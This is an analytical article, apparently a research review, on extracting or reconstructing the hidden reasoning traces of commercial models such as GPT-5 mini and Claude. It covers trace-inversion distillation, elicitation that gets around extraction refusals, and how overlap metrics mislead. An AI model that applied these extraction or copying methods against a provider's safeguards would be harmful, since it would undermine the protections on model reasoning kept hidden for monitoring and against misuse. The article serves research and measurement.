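# Recovering the hidden reasoning of AI models: how much can be elicited, how closely it matches the original, and what it is worth for copying

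## Hidden reasoning and the attempts to recover it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It generates this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, like the rest of its output. OpenAI has hidden this text from users since releasing its first reasoning model in 2024. Google and Anthropic showed it for a while, then replaced it with summaries in 2025. Since March 2026, several research groups have tried to recover the hidden text or to reconstruct something equally useful for copying the model.

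### What a trace contains and what the user sees

OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company explained that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, had taught o1 to notice and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI found that accuracy rose both with more training and with more of the reasoning o1 wrote before answering, so each accounts for part of the gap.

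A trace therefore looks more like rough work than a proof. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes Claude models restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. For a programming task, the trace may contain a plan, a draft of the code and a correction to the draft, as VentureBeat noted in *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for a single response, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

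The user gets much less than the full reasoning trace. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reproduces the answer and reasoning summary that GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, returned for a school problem about vectors. The problem gives $\vec{a}=(1,2)$ and $\vec{b}=(-3,2)$ and asks for the number $k$ for which $k\vec{a}+\vec{b}$ points along $\vec{a}-3\vec{b}$ or directly against it. The answer is a clean derivation that ends in $k=-1/3$. The summary describes a plan in a few sentences (first compute this, then set up a proportion, then solve) but gives no intermediate results, and its first step wrongly describes $k$ as the sum of the two vectors. Neither text shows any other approach the model may have tried and abandoned. From the token counts that OpenAI reports for each request, Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5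 mini's traces averaged about 3,200 tokens and its summaries about 690, roughly a fifth as long.

### What the providers hide, and since when

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not currently return raw traces through the APIs of their hosted reasoning models (an API is the interface through which other programs send requests). OpenAI and Google, for its Gemini models, supply a summary if the developer asks for one. Anthropic has the tightest rules. No display setting returns the raw text, a separate model writes the summary, and the newest Claude models return an empty field by default. On several of those models, a request to reproduce the reasoning in the answer may be refused, and Anthropic labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". All three companies charge for the full trace, including the part the customer never sees. In some settings they also give the customer an encrypted copy so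 that the model can use its earlier reasoning later in the conversation.

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning text from the day it released the model. In February 2025, it made the reasoning summaries for a later model, o3-mini, more detailed. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the new summaries "a big step closer" but confirmed that they were still not the raw traces (Mezha.Media, *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail*, 2025).

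Google first removed raw reasoning traces from its API but kept them in AI Studio, its web workbench for developers. Around its developer conference in May 2025, it replaced them with summaries in AI Studio too. Developers complained in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. A Google employee replied there that the API had already lacked raw thoughts for months and that the change was cosmetic, because the model still reasoned in full and the summary came afterwards.

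Anthropic began summarizing its models' reasoning in the same month, with the release of Claude 4 on 22 May 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had returned its full reasoning, and it continued to do so after newer models stopped, according to *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide of mid-2025. Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement says that a smaller model at first condensed only the longest traces, about 5% of them, and that users saw the rest in full. Customers who needed all the reasoning in full could ask Anthropic's sales department for access. Today users see at most a summary, even of short traces.

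### The reasons they gave

OpenAI's 2024 announcement gives the fullest explanation for hiding the trace, and its main argument is about monitoring. If a trace is legible and faithful, overseers can read it for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating a user. This requires the model to be free to write what it likes there, so OpenAI decided not to train the trace to follow its content policies. The trace may therefore contain things OpenAI does not want customers to see, so the company hides it. The announcement also lists user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took the last phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop, and he was unhappy with the decision. OpenAI's later guide, *Better performance from reasoning models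 using the Responses API*, gives the reason as "For safety".

When Anthropic still showed Claude 3.7's full reasoning traces, its post *Visible extended thinking* warned that malicious users might study them to find better ways around the model's safeguards. When it switched to summaries, Anthropic said it wanted to keep visibility for users "while better securing our models", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). Anthropic's current guide uses the phrase "preventing misuse". Both phrases could include copying, but they don't mention it explicitly.

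Google's staff gave product reasons. One employee wrote in the forum thread that very few people read the raw thoughts in the Gemini app. A product manager for the API added in *Massive Regression* that teams sometimes have to weigh "a lot of pros and cons", but did not list them.

Protection against copying is one of several motives for hiding reasoning, and of the three companies, only OpenAI came close to naming it when the hiding began. The motive has since become more prominent. Zhang and colleagues write that some owners regard exposed traces as a risk to their intellectual property, and in 2026 the companies themselves reported campaigns to copy their models. The experiments on recovery are mostly relevant to this motive. Even if a rival could get the same benefit without the raw trace, that would not weaken OpenAI's case for leaving the trace untrained and hidden so that the company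 can monitor it.

### Why the text matters to a copier

The method of copying at issue is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. Training runs token by token. The student receives the question and the teacher's text up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token; the training procedure then adjusts the student so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. For a question $x$ and a training text with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, it minimises

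$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

A reasoning step that does not appear in the text adds nothing to this sum. A student trained only on the finished answer to the vector problem practices writing tidy derivations. If the text also includes a trace before the answer, the student practices trying a step, doubting it and going back as well. The formula has no term for where the text came from, so an invented trace can teach as much as a genuine one if the text is equally good. A recovered trace may therefore be very useful to a copier even if it is quite unlike what the teacher wrote.

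### Three different things called recovery

The word "recovery" covers three processes in this literature, and they support different conclusions.

A model may repeat a reasoning trace that it has already written, in which case the recovered text is a more or less accurate copy of the original. In the clearest example, *EchoCoT* (2026) reports experiments that made models reproduce a substantial fraction of their hidden traces almost word for word.

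A model may also work through a problem from scratch in text that the user can read. This text need not copy any hidden reasoning, and there may be none to copy. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) studies such reasoning, written outside the channel the provider set aside for it, and uses it to compare how leading commercial models work through problems.

A second model may instead write a plausible trace from the visible material: the question, the answer and perhaps the summary. Zhang and colleagues do this to train a student model, so they accept that their synthetic traces "may or may not match" the target's real reasoning. Another reconstruction study, *RECAST* (2026), likewise treats its output as a proxy for the hidden trace.

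Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether a trace is a model's original reasoning or a reconstruction. The trace that Zhang and colleagues reconstructed for the vector problem reads like a transcript of somebody thinking. It begins with "Okay, let's see", includes some hesitation over what "direction" means and a later check for other solutions, and arrives at $-1/3$. But a 7-billion-parameter model wrote it, already had the correct answer, and had never seen any of GPT-5 mini's reasoning.

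### Native, conditioned and elicited traces

Even when the text does come from the target model, asking the model to show its reasoning can change that reasoning. To account for this, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, record three traces for each question. The native trace is the one the model writes when asked the question normally. The conditioned trace is the hidden one it writes when the request also asks it to show its reasoning. The elicited trace is the reasoning the user receives from that request.

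Take a made-up case. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5.

| Trace | What the model was asked | Visible to the user? | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | The question alone | No | 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, so 53. Wait, 15 is in both lists, and so is 30. Six of those. So 47. |
| Conditioned | The question, plus a request to show the reasoning | No | They want the steps. 33 plus 20, minus the 6 multiples of 15, is 47. Set it out in order. |
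| Elicited | The same as for the conditioned trace | Yes | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both. 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. |

The elicited trace is a fair account of the conditioned trace but a poor account of the native one, because it omits the false start at 53 and the correction that a student might have learned from. A researcher who compared only the elicited and native traces would find a mismatch, but could not tell whether the elicited trace was invented for the user or was an accurate account of hidden reasoning that the request had already altered. A researcher who compared only the elicited and conditioned traces would find a good match, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the user had obtained what the model normally writes.

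Lu and colleagues point out that training a student on the elicited text also does not establish whether the text reflects the teacher's reasoning. The student may improve because it does, or simply because the text is a decent explanation.

Researchers need the hidden traces to make these comparisons, and they can get them only from an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model and record everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the raw chain of thought is available from the open-weight gpt-oss but not from the company's hosted models. Lu and colleagues used only open-weight Qwen3 models, citing the commercial providers' terms of use. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds. They compared reconstructed traces with real ones for DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public. For GPT-5 mini they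 had only the answer, the summary and a token count, so they judged the reconstruction by how much a student model improved.

The direct check requires an open-weight model, on which researchers have to simulate the hiding themselves, and a commercial service may have defences that the simulation lacks, such as Anthropic's refusals. A high success rate on Qwen3 is therefore weaker evidence about Claude or GPT than it looks. The recorded trace is also only the text the model wrote before its answer, and whether that text reflects the computation that produced the answer is a separate dispute.

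Each experiment raises three questions. The first is how close the recovered text comes to the native trace, and whether it comes any closer than a second attempt by the same model would. The second is what a student model can learn from the recovered text that it could not learn from the answers and summaries the provider already releases. The third is how much more money and effort a copier needs because the trace is hidden.

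## How the overlap between two traces is measured

Most of the studies measure how close a recovered text comes to the original by counting the words and word sequences that the two share. These counts take little computation and are easy to repeat, but they are also easy to misread, because two traces for the same question share a lot of vocabulary even if one was written without access to the other.

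A small multiplication shows the problem. Suppose the first line below is the hidden trace (the reference) and the other three are possible recovered versions.

- Reference: "12 times 15 is 10 times 15 plus 2 times 15 so 180"
- Near-copy: "12 times 15 is 10 times 15 plus 2 times 15 giving 180"
- Independent solution: "12 times 15 is 12 times 10 plus 12 times 5 so 180"
- Paraphrase: "ten fifteens make 150 and two more make 30 which together give 180"

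All four traces are 13 words long. The near-copy differs from the reference in one word. The independent solution splits the 15 instead of the 12, so its calculation is different. The paraphrase gives the same calculation as the reference in different words.

### Shared words and shared sequences

Token F1 treats each text as a bag of words and ignores their order. If a word $w$ occurs $n_r(w)$ times in the reference $r$ and $n_c(w)$ times in the candidate $c$, the number of shared words is

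$$m=\sum_w \min\big(n_r(w),\,n_c(w)\big).$$

Precision is $m/|c|$, the shared part of the candidate, and recall is $m/|r|$, the shared part of the reference. Token F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2m}{|c|+|r|}.$$

For the independent solution, "times" occurs three times in both texts and adds 3. "12" occurs once in the reference and three times in the candidate, so it adds 1. "15" also adds 1, because it occurs once in the candidate and more often in the reference. Each of "is", "10", "plus", "so" and "180" adds 1. The total is $m=10$, so $F_1=20/26=10/13$, or about 0.77. Padding and omissions lower a candidate's score, but word order doesn't affect it.

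ROUGE is a family of scores designed for grading automatic summaries. The F1 form of ROUGE-1 is the same calculation as token F1, and ROUGE-2 applies that calculation to pairs of neighbouring words. The independent solution shares four of its 12 pairs with the reference ("12 times", "times 15", "15 is" and "so 180"), so its ROUGE-2 score is 0.33.

BLEU comes from machine translation and combines sequences of one to four words. With $p_n$ as the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference (counting repeats as above), the usual version is

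$$\text{BLEU}=\min\big(1,\,e^{1-|r|/|c|}\big)\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The first factor lowers the score of a candidate that is shorter than the reference. Here it equals 1, and the four shares are 10/13, 4/12, 2/11 and 1/10, so the score is 0.26.

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the score is $2L/(|c|+|r|)$. The independent solution and the reference share "12 times 15 is … times … plus … times … so 180", which is nine words, so ROUGE-L is 9/13, or 0.69. The score does depend on word order, but scattered common words can add up to a long sequence.

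The Jaccard overlap of five-word sequences is much stricter. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct five-word sequences in the two texts, it is

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The reference and the independent solution contain nine such sequences each and have none in common.

Token-EM, the exact-match token share, is the main measure in *EchoCoT*. It is the fraction of the reference's tokens that reappear in exactly matching spans $s_1, s_2, \dots$, with insertions and deletions allowed between the spans:

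$$\text{Token-EM}=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_k |s_k|.$$

The score depends on the minimum span length. If a single word counts as a span, the independent solution can reach 9/13, the same as its ROUGE-L. If a span needs at least two words, as in the table below, only "12 times 15 is" and "so 180" count, and the score is 6/13.

| Measure | Near-copy | Independent solution | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 and ROUGE-1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
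| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Token-EM (spans of two words or more) | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Five-word Jaccard | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The near-copy and the independent solution have similar scores in the first row and very different scores in the last. Long exact sequences rarely match by chance, so they are better evidence of copying than short ones. But changing a single word can remove five five-word matches. If somebody replaced every tenth word of a long trace, half of its five-word sequences would remain intact and the Jaccard score would drop to about 0.33.

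None of these scores measures whether two texts contain the same reasoning. The paraphrase uses exactly the same method as the reference but scores close to zero, while a text that uses a different method scores 0.77.

### Length, and the test for a near-verbatim copy

Length error is simpler still:

$$E_{\text{len}}=\left|\frac{|c|}{|r|}-1\right|.$$

All three candidates above have a length error of 0, so a match in length alone is weak evidence of similarity. The scale is also lopsided, since an empty text has an error of 1 while a text ten times as long as the original has an error of 9. A few very long outputs can therefore dominate an average.

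*EchoCoT* combines the two measures, counting a recovery as near-verbatim if the length error is at most 0.1 and Token-EM is at least 0.9. It also reports results for two stricter pairs of thresholds (0.05 with 0.95, and 0.01 with 0.99). The length condition excludes a text that contains the whole trace plus several pages of other material, which would have a Token-EM of 1. The Token-EM condition excludes the paraphrase, whose length error is within the limit.

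### When only a summary is available

Researchers have to judge a trace from a closed commercial model by the reported token count and, for some models, the summary. They can calculate only an approximate length error from the token count, because they and the provider split text into tokens differently. Even a perfect copy could therefore show a small error.

To check the content, *EchoCoT* uses summary token recall:

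$$R_{\text{sum}}=\frac{\text{summary tokens that also occur in the candidate}}{\text{all summary tokens}}.$$

It leaves out precision because a summary omits detail, and a faithful trace should not lose points for including it. But because extra text is not penalized, a long, rambling candidate may cover much of the summary by chance. Conversely, a faithful trace can score low if the summary is worded differently. For example, if the reference is summarized as "Split 12 into 10 and 2, multiply each by 15, add", the reference contains only four of these 11 words, and the independent solution contains three.

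*EchoCoT* tests summary token recall on 1,024 cases from open-weight models, where the real traces were available. The rank correlation between this measure and token F1 against the real trace was 0.532, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order. The correlation was generally stronger where the lengths already matched. *EchoCoT* then uses a fitted line to convert recalls of 0.629, 0.743 and 0.857 into estimated token F1 scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but a correlation of about 0.5 makes these estimates very rough for any single trace. The line is also hard to apply to commercial models, because GPT-4.1 mini wrote the summaries for the open-weight cases, and a provider's own summarizer may follow the trace's wording more or less closely.

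The other summary measure is the entailment score, the share of the summary's claims that the candidate supports:

$$E_{\text{ent}}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, splits the summary into separate claims and judges whether the candidate supports each one. The summary of the multiplication contains three claims: the 12 splits into 10 and 2, each part is multiplied by 15, and the products are added. The paraphrase supports all three, while the independent solution supports only the last. So this score depends on the method, not the wording. But it covers only what the summary mentions, so a candidate could support every claim and still get all the false starts wrong. A second attempt by the same model would also often use the same method and score high, so an entailment score means little without a second attempt's score to compare it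 with.

### Two attempts by the same model

*Capable yet Parsimonious* provides that comparison for the wording measures. Its experiment used 80 competition mathematics problems and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. Each model wrote ten native traces per problem. The researchers drew ten of the 45 possible pairs for each problem, scored the overlap within each pair, and averaged the scores first within each problem and then across problems.

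| Two independent native traces by | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Five-word Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.613 | 0.198 | 0.017 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.588 | 0.196 | 0.019 |

About 60% of the words match because both traces use the numbers and symbols of the same problem, along with the model's habitual vocabulary. Far fewer match in order. ROUGE-L was 0.69 for the two short multiplications, but it drops to 0.2 over thousands of tokens because the two attempts try things in a different order. The traces share very few exact five-word sequences. If they are equally long, a Jaccard score of 0.017 means that about one in thirty of each trace's sequences also appears in the other.

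Two traces that the model writes separately for the same problem have a ROUGE-1 of 0.6 on these problems, so the same score between a recovered trace and the original does not mean that 60% of the original was recovered. A score near this baseline shows that the recovered text has the right topic, manner and approximate length, but not that it is the particular trace the model wrote. The lowest of *EchoCoT*'s three estimated levels, a token F1 of 0.7, is also not far above the baseline. By contrast, a copy of the original with every tenth word replaced would have a five-word overlap nearly twenty times the baseline for that measure.

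A model that never saw the hidden trace can write one that scores about as high on ROUGE-L as the original model's own second attempt. *EchoCoT* had another model write traces for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 from the question, the answer and a summary, much as Zhang and colleagues do. Compared with the real traces, these scored 0.215 and 0.179, though on a broader mix of questions.

### Resemblance and recovery

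A copy of one hidden trace should match that trace much better than it matches the model's other traces for the same question. Lu and colleagues ran this test on two Qwen3 models. They asked each question several times and recorded the conditioned trace and the elicited trace each time. They compared each elicited trace with the conditioned trace from its own run and with those from other runs of the same question.

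The difference was small. For Qwen3-14B, ROUGE-L was 0.197 within a run and 0.181 across runs; for Qwen3-32B, it was 0.209 and 0.191. Lu and colleagues also checked how often the most similar conditioned trace came from the same run. By ROUGE-L, it did 33% of the time for the smaller model and 34% for the larger. How this compares with chance depends on the number of runs to choose from, which they describe only as "multiple". Random guessing would do equally well with three runs, but with ten, 33% would be clear evidence of a link, though not that one trace closely copies the other.

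This test is more informative than a high average overlap because the question, the model and the request are the same on both sides of the comparison. Their contributions to the score cancel out, so the remaining gap measures how much of the overlap is specific to the run the text was elicited from. In this experiment, the gap was 0.016 to 0.017 ROUGE-L.

Another way to check whether a matching trace was recovered or is merely similar is to remove the hidden trace from the model's context before the model can repeat it. When *EchoCoT* did this, near-verbatim matches fell to zero. This is good evidence that the model had produced the earlier matches by copying the hidden trace rather than by solving the problem again in a similar way.

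### Why the baseline is not a fixed threshold

The papers differ in too many ways for a ROUGE-L score of 0.2 to mark the line between resemblance and recovery in every study.

The scores differ first in how they count. The baseline uses sequences of words, while other scores use a model's tokens. Zhang and colleagues report both token F1 and ROUGE-1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The two are nominally the same calculation, yet for one set of short traces they came out at 35.4 and 26.8, so they must split the text or count the matches differently. A reader who compared one paper's token F1 with another's ROUGE-1 could be off by eight or nine points for that reason alone.

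Length can have a larger effect. If a researcher recovers the first fifth of a trace word for word, precision is 1 and recall is 0.2, so token F1 is 0.33. That is lower than the 0.6 for an independent full-length attempt, even though only the excerpt is genuine recovery. Cutting long traces before scoring them also changes the result.

The baseline depends on the sampling settings, because a language model picks each token partly at random and its user can often adjust how much. With little randomness, two runs stay close together and the baseline rises. In the extreme case the runs could be almost identical, and even a perfect match would not distinguish one from another. The baseline also depends on the questions, since two traces have less room to differ on an easy problem with one obvious method than on an olympiad problem. The published baseline covers only competition mathematics.

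Studies also differ in which outputs they score. *EchoCoT* counts attempts that never got started as failures in its success rates. When Lu and colleagues tested defences, they calculated similarity only for outputs their program could separate into reasoning and answer. For Qwen3-14B alone, they report a ROUGE-L between the conditioned and elicited traces of 0.197 in the test above, but 0.482, 0.618 and 0.730 in other experiments. Given that variation within one paper, a gap of 0.05 between two papers means very little. Each study needs its own same-model baseline, measured on its own questions and with its own settings.

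### Measures that look past the wording

Lu and colleagues also tried scores meant to capture meaning. For one of them, step F1, GPT-5 mini breaks both traces into small reasoning steps and pairs up the equivalent ones, and F1 is calculated on steps instead of words. When they simply asked Qwen3-14B to repeat its reasoning, the text it returned scored 0.263 against the native trace in ROUGE-L but 0.907 in step F1, because it contained nearly all the same steps in different words. Step F1 shows whether two texts solve a problem in the same way, which word counts cannot, but it is no better at identifying a copy. In the test across runs, it was 0.686 for traces from the same run and 0.657 for traces from different ones.

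Comparing final answers helps check whether the request for reasoning disturbed the model's work. *EchoCoT* reports that the answers given during extraction matched the ordinary ones in 84% to 93% of cases, and concludes that the core reasoning was largely preserved. That conclusion is generous for questions with one right answer, because a good model can reach it by several routes. All four texts about 12 times 15, for example, end in 180. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows that something changed. Match rates are also hard to compare between papers. Lu and colleagues report rates below 40% in their main tests on questions from the same public collection. The models differ, but the method of matching answers probably accounts for some of the gap.

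*Capable yet Parsimonious* compares the mix of step types in two sets of traces. A language model labels each piece of a trace as reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying or monitoring, and the researchers compare the average share of each label in the two sets. This can show whether the recovered text has the same mix of steps as native reasoning, including the checking and exploring that a polished solution leaves out. It cannot identify a particular trace, or even the model that produced it, because the commercial models in the study all had broadly similar mixes.

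The paper argues that its traces come close to native ones in accuracy, wording and step types together, and that this would be hard to achieve "without reproducing the underlying reasoning". But two independent native traces also agree in all three. The similarity is therefore decent evidence that the model is doing the same kind of reasoning, but it doesn't show whether any particular hidden trace has been reproduced.

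The accuracy of a student model trained on the elicited text measures how useful the text is to a copier, but cannot show that the text matches the teacher's hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues treat student accuracy as their main result and the overlap scores as auxiliary. Student accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of the same student before training and after training on only the teacher's answers and summaries.

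## Reconstructing traces from answers and summaries

Trace inversion, a method Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, reconstructs reasoning traces from the answers and summaries a provider shows, then trains a student model on the reconstructed traces. Their paper measures how much these traces overlap with real ones and how much the student improves. The student improves by much less than the headline figure suggests, and much of the improvement may come from a model other than the one being copied.

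### How trace inversion works

Trace inversion starts from an open-weight reasoning model, here called the source model. For each question $x$, the researchers have the source model's answer $a$, its full trace $t$, and a short summary $s$ that they produced by compressing the trace. They then train an inversion model to expand the question, answer and summary back into the trace. If the trace consists of the tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$, the training minimises

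$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, a, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The researchers also trained a version without $s$, for providers that show only the answer.

The trained inversion model then receives each question with the teacher's answer and summary, and writes a trace. The student learns to produce this trace, followed by the teacher's answer, from the question alone. In the main experiments the teacher answered 10,000 questions. Zhang and colleagues built the inversion model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Their two students were the same Qwen model and a Llama model from Meta.

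The training rewards a trace that the source model would plausibly have written to reach the given answer. The inversion model has no information about which approaches the teacher tried and dropped unless the summary mentions them.

In one of the paper's examples, a platoon has two soldiers left over when it splits into brigades of 7, and two left over again with brigades of 12. The task is to find how many soldiers must join it so that both divisions come out evenly. The platoon's size is 2 more than a multiple of 84, so the answer is 82. When the researchers only prompted a model to write out the reasoning, without any training, it reached 82 in the first paragraph and again in each of the others. The trained inversion model's text is much more like a real trace. It tries a platoon of 86, gets −2, recovers, adds "Wait, no" and starts again, and near the end it checks the answer for platoons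 of 2, 86 and 170. But the inversion model invented the misstep over −2. It had the right answer from the start, and the summary it worked from contains no such misstep.

### How much the traces overlap with R1's

For the comparison with DeepSeek-R1's real traces, Zhang and colleagues used two source models: R1 itself and R1-Distill, a smaller and weaker model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

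| How the inversion model was made | Summary given? | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | Yes | 35.4 | 17.6 | 979 |
| Prompting alone | No | 37.6 | 18.0 | 1,040 |
| Trained on R1-Distill's traces | Yes | 52.8 | 24.8 | 4,972 |
| Trained on R1-Distill's traces | No | 49.0 | 21.7 | 5,434 |
| Trained on R1's traces | Yes | 58.0 | 29.0 | 5,767 |
| Trained on R1's traces | No | 57.1 | 28.0 | 6,021 |

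Zhang and colleagues treat the R1-trained model as an upper bound and the R1-Distill version as the realistic attack. This is sensible because a copier who already has the teacher's traces doesn't need to reconstruct them. But even the realistic version had some help, because R1-Distill learned to reason from R1's outputs and its traces therefore resemble R1's in style. Someone copying another company's model may not find a source of traces so similar to the teacher's.

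Training raises the scores a lot, and much of the rise comes from longer texts. R1's real traces average 6,131 tokens, while the prompted texts average 979. A text of 979 tokens can share at most 979 with the real trace, which limits F1 to about 27.5 at these average lengths. (The paper's token F1 of 35.4 is above that limit, possibly because lengths vary between problems or because the score counts each distinct word only once. The ROUGE-1 for the same texts, 26.8, is just below it.) So the prompted texts were bound to score badly, and their low scores aren't evidence that prompting gets the reasoning wrong.

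The most informative comparison in the table is between the results with and without the summary. The summary is the only one of the inversion model's three inputs made from the hidden trace. Yet removing it lowered the R1-trained model's F1 by less than one point, from 58.0 to 57.1, and its ROUGE-L by one point. Nearly all of the overlap must therefore come from the question, the answer, and what the inversion model had learned about how R1 writes.

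This also affects the comparison with the same-model baseline of about 0.6 for ROUGE-1 and 0.2 for ROUGE-L. The R1-trained inversion model scores higher on both, at 0.67 and 0.29, but this may not mean it recovered anything of the particular trace, since it still scores 0.65 and 0.28 without the summary. The excess over the baseline probably comes from different questions and different ways of counting. Some of it may also come from the answers, because the final answer in the paper's examples is a worked solution that already shows the method the teacher settled on. A second R1 trace for each question would show how much overlap to expect from R1's general tendencies alone, but neither of the paper's two overlap comparisons includes one.

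The summary matters more when R1-Distill is the source. Removing it lowers F1 by 3.8 points and ROUGE-2 from 29.7 to 21.9. One explanation is that the summaries contain some of R1's wording and choice of steps, which the R1-trained model could supply from its own training but the weaker model could not. In that case, the summaries would provide information about R1 in general as much as about the individual trace.

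The paper's text also gives a token recovery of 81% for the realistic attack. This appears to be the average length of the reconstructions divided by that of the real traces (4,972 / 6,131 = 0.811). If so, unrelated text of the same length would have scored the same. Calculated this way, recovery rises from 81% to 89% when the summary is removed, because the reconstructions get longer, even though every overlap score gets worse. A rough calculation from the average lengths and either token F1 or ROUGE-1 suggests that the reconstruction contains about half of the real trace's words, in any order. Most of those are words that any trace for the same question would contain.

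### What the student learned

Zhang and colleagues tested the students on MATH500, which has 500 competition mathematics problems, and on JEEBench, whose questions are drawn from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved after each kind of training.

| What the student trained on | R1 as teacher: MATH500 | R1 as teacher: JEEBench | GPT-5 mini as teacher: MATH500 | GPT-5 mini as teacher: JEEBench |
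|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untouched student) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 58.0 | 21.5 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 56.8 | 11.7 |
| R1-Distill's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 63.2 | 19.7 |
| Reconstructed traces, R1-Distill as source | 71.8 | 36.3 | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as source | 77.6 (no summaries) | 44.9 (no summaries) | 77.6 | 42.3 |
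| R1's own traces | 79.8 | 44.8 | 79.8 | 44.8 |

When R1 is the teacher, the last row shows how much its real traces are worth. There is no such row for GPT-5 mini because its real traces are hidden, and R1's traces are only those of the source model.

In the headline result, the student scored 56.8% on MATH500 after training on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries and 77.6% after training on reconstructed traces, a gain of 20.8 points. But the student scored 71.2% before any of this training. Training on answers and summaries lowered its score by 14.4 points, so more than two thirds of the gain comes from avoiding that drop. The improvement over the original student is 6.4 points. On JEEBench, reconstructed traces gave a gain of 30.6 points over training on answers and summaries, and 14.0 points over the original student, which is still substantial.

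Training on a much stronger model's correct answers made the student worse on both tests, whichever teacher supplied them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Alibaba had already tuned the student carefully for problems of this kind, and that training it on short answers disrupts the step-by-step reasoning it had learned. This fits the way distillation works, because a student trained on text that goes almost straight to the result will do the same, even though it needs the intermediate steps more than its teacher does.

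The damage varies a lot. Training on R1's answers raised the Llama student's MATH500 score slightly, from 42.1% to 44.0%, but training on GPT-5 mini's answers lowered it to 11.6%. Summaries that the researchers made from R1's traces helped the Qwen student a little, while GPT-5 mini's own summaries cut the student's JEEBench score almost in half compared with answers alone. GPT-5 mini's summaries mostly describe plans, so a student that imitates them may be practising how to talk about solving a problem rather than how to solve it. This is a guess, but it would explain why a summary can help an inversion model and still harm a student trained directly on it.

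### Where the skill came from

To get the 77.6%, the researchers first trained the inversion model on R1's traces. A student trained directly on those traces, with no input from GPT-5 mini, scored 79.8% on MATH500 and 44.8% on JEEBench. Anyone able to run this version of the attack would therefore have got slightly better results by training on R1's traces directly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that R1 is about as good as GPT-5 mini on these tests (91.6% and 92.0% on MATH500), so a copier had little to gain from GPT-5 mini. They expect trace inversion to be more valuable when the teacher is much better than every available source of traces.

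Another comparison strengthens this doubt. With the R1-trained inversion model, the student scored 77.6% on MATH500 whether GPT-5 mini supplied the answers and summaries or R1 supplied the answers alone. The strong-source result therefore shows that R1's way of reasoning can reach a student through an inversion model, but it doesn't establish whether any of GPT-5 mini's reasoning did.

The results with R1-Distill as the source are better evidence. A student trained on R1-Distill's own traces scored 63.2% on MATH500 and 19.7% on JEEBench. An inversion model trained on those same traces reconstructed reasoning from GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries, and a student trained on the reconstructions scored 73.2% and 31.6%. The source is the same in both cases, so the gains of ten to twelve points must come from GPT-5 mini's outputs or from the inversion process.

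It is less clear what in the outputs helped. R1-Distill solves only 32.6% of JEEBench, against 82.4% for GPT-5 mini, so on hard questions its own traces will often lead to wrong answers. A reconstruction has to end with the teacher's answer, which is usually right, so some of the gain may simply come from correct training data. The experiments with R1 as teacher roughly separate the effect of the answers from that of the summaries. On MATH500, the student went from 63.2% with R1-Distill's traces to 66.4% with reconstructions from R1's answers alone, and to 71.8% when the inversion model also had the summaries. On JEEBench the three figures are 19.7%, 29.7% and 36.3%. The summaries therefore raised the student's accuracy by five to seven points, though they made little difference to the overlap scores. A provider that wants to protect its model has more reason to worry about summaries than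 the overlap scores suggest.

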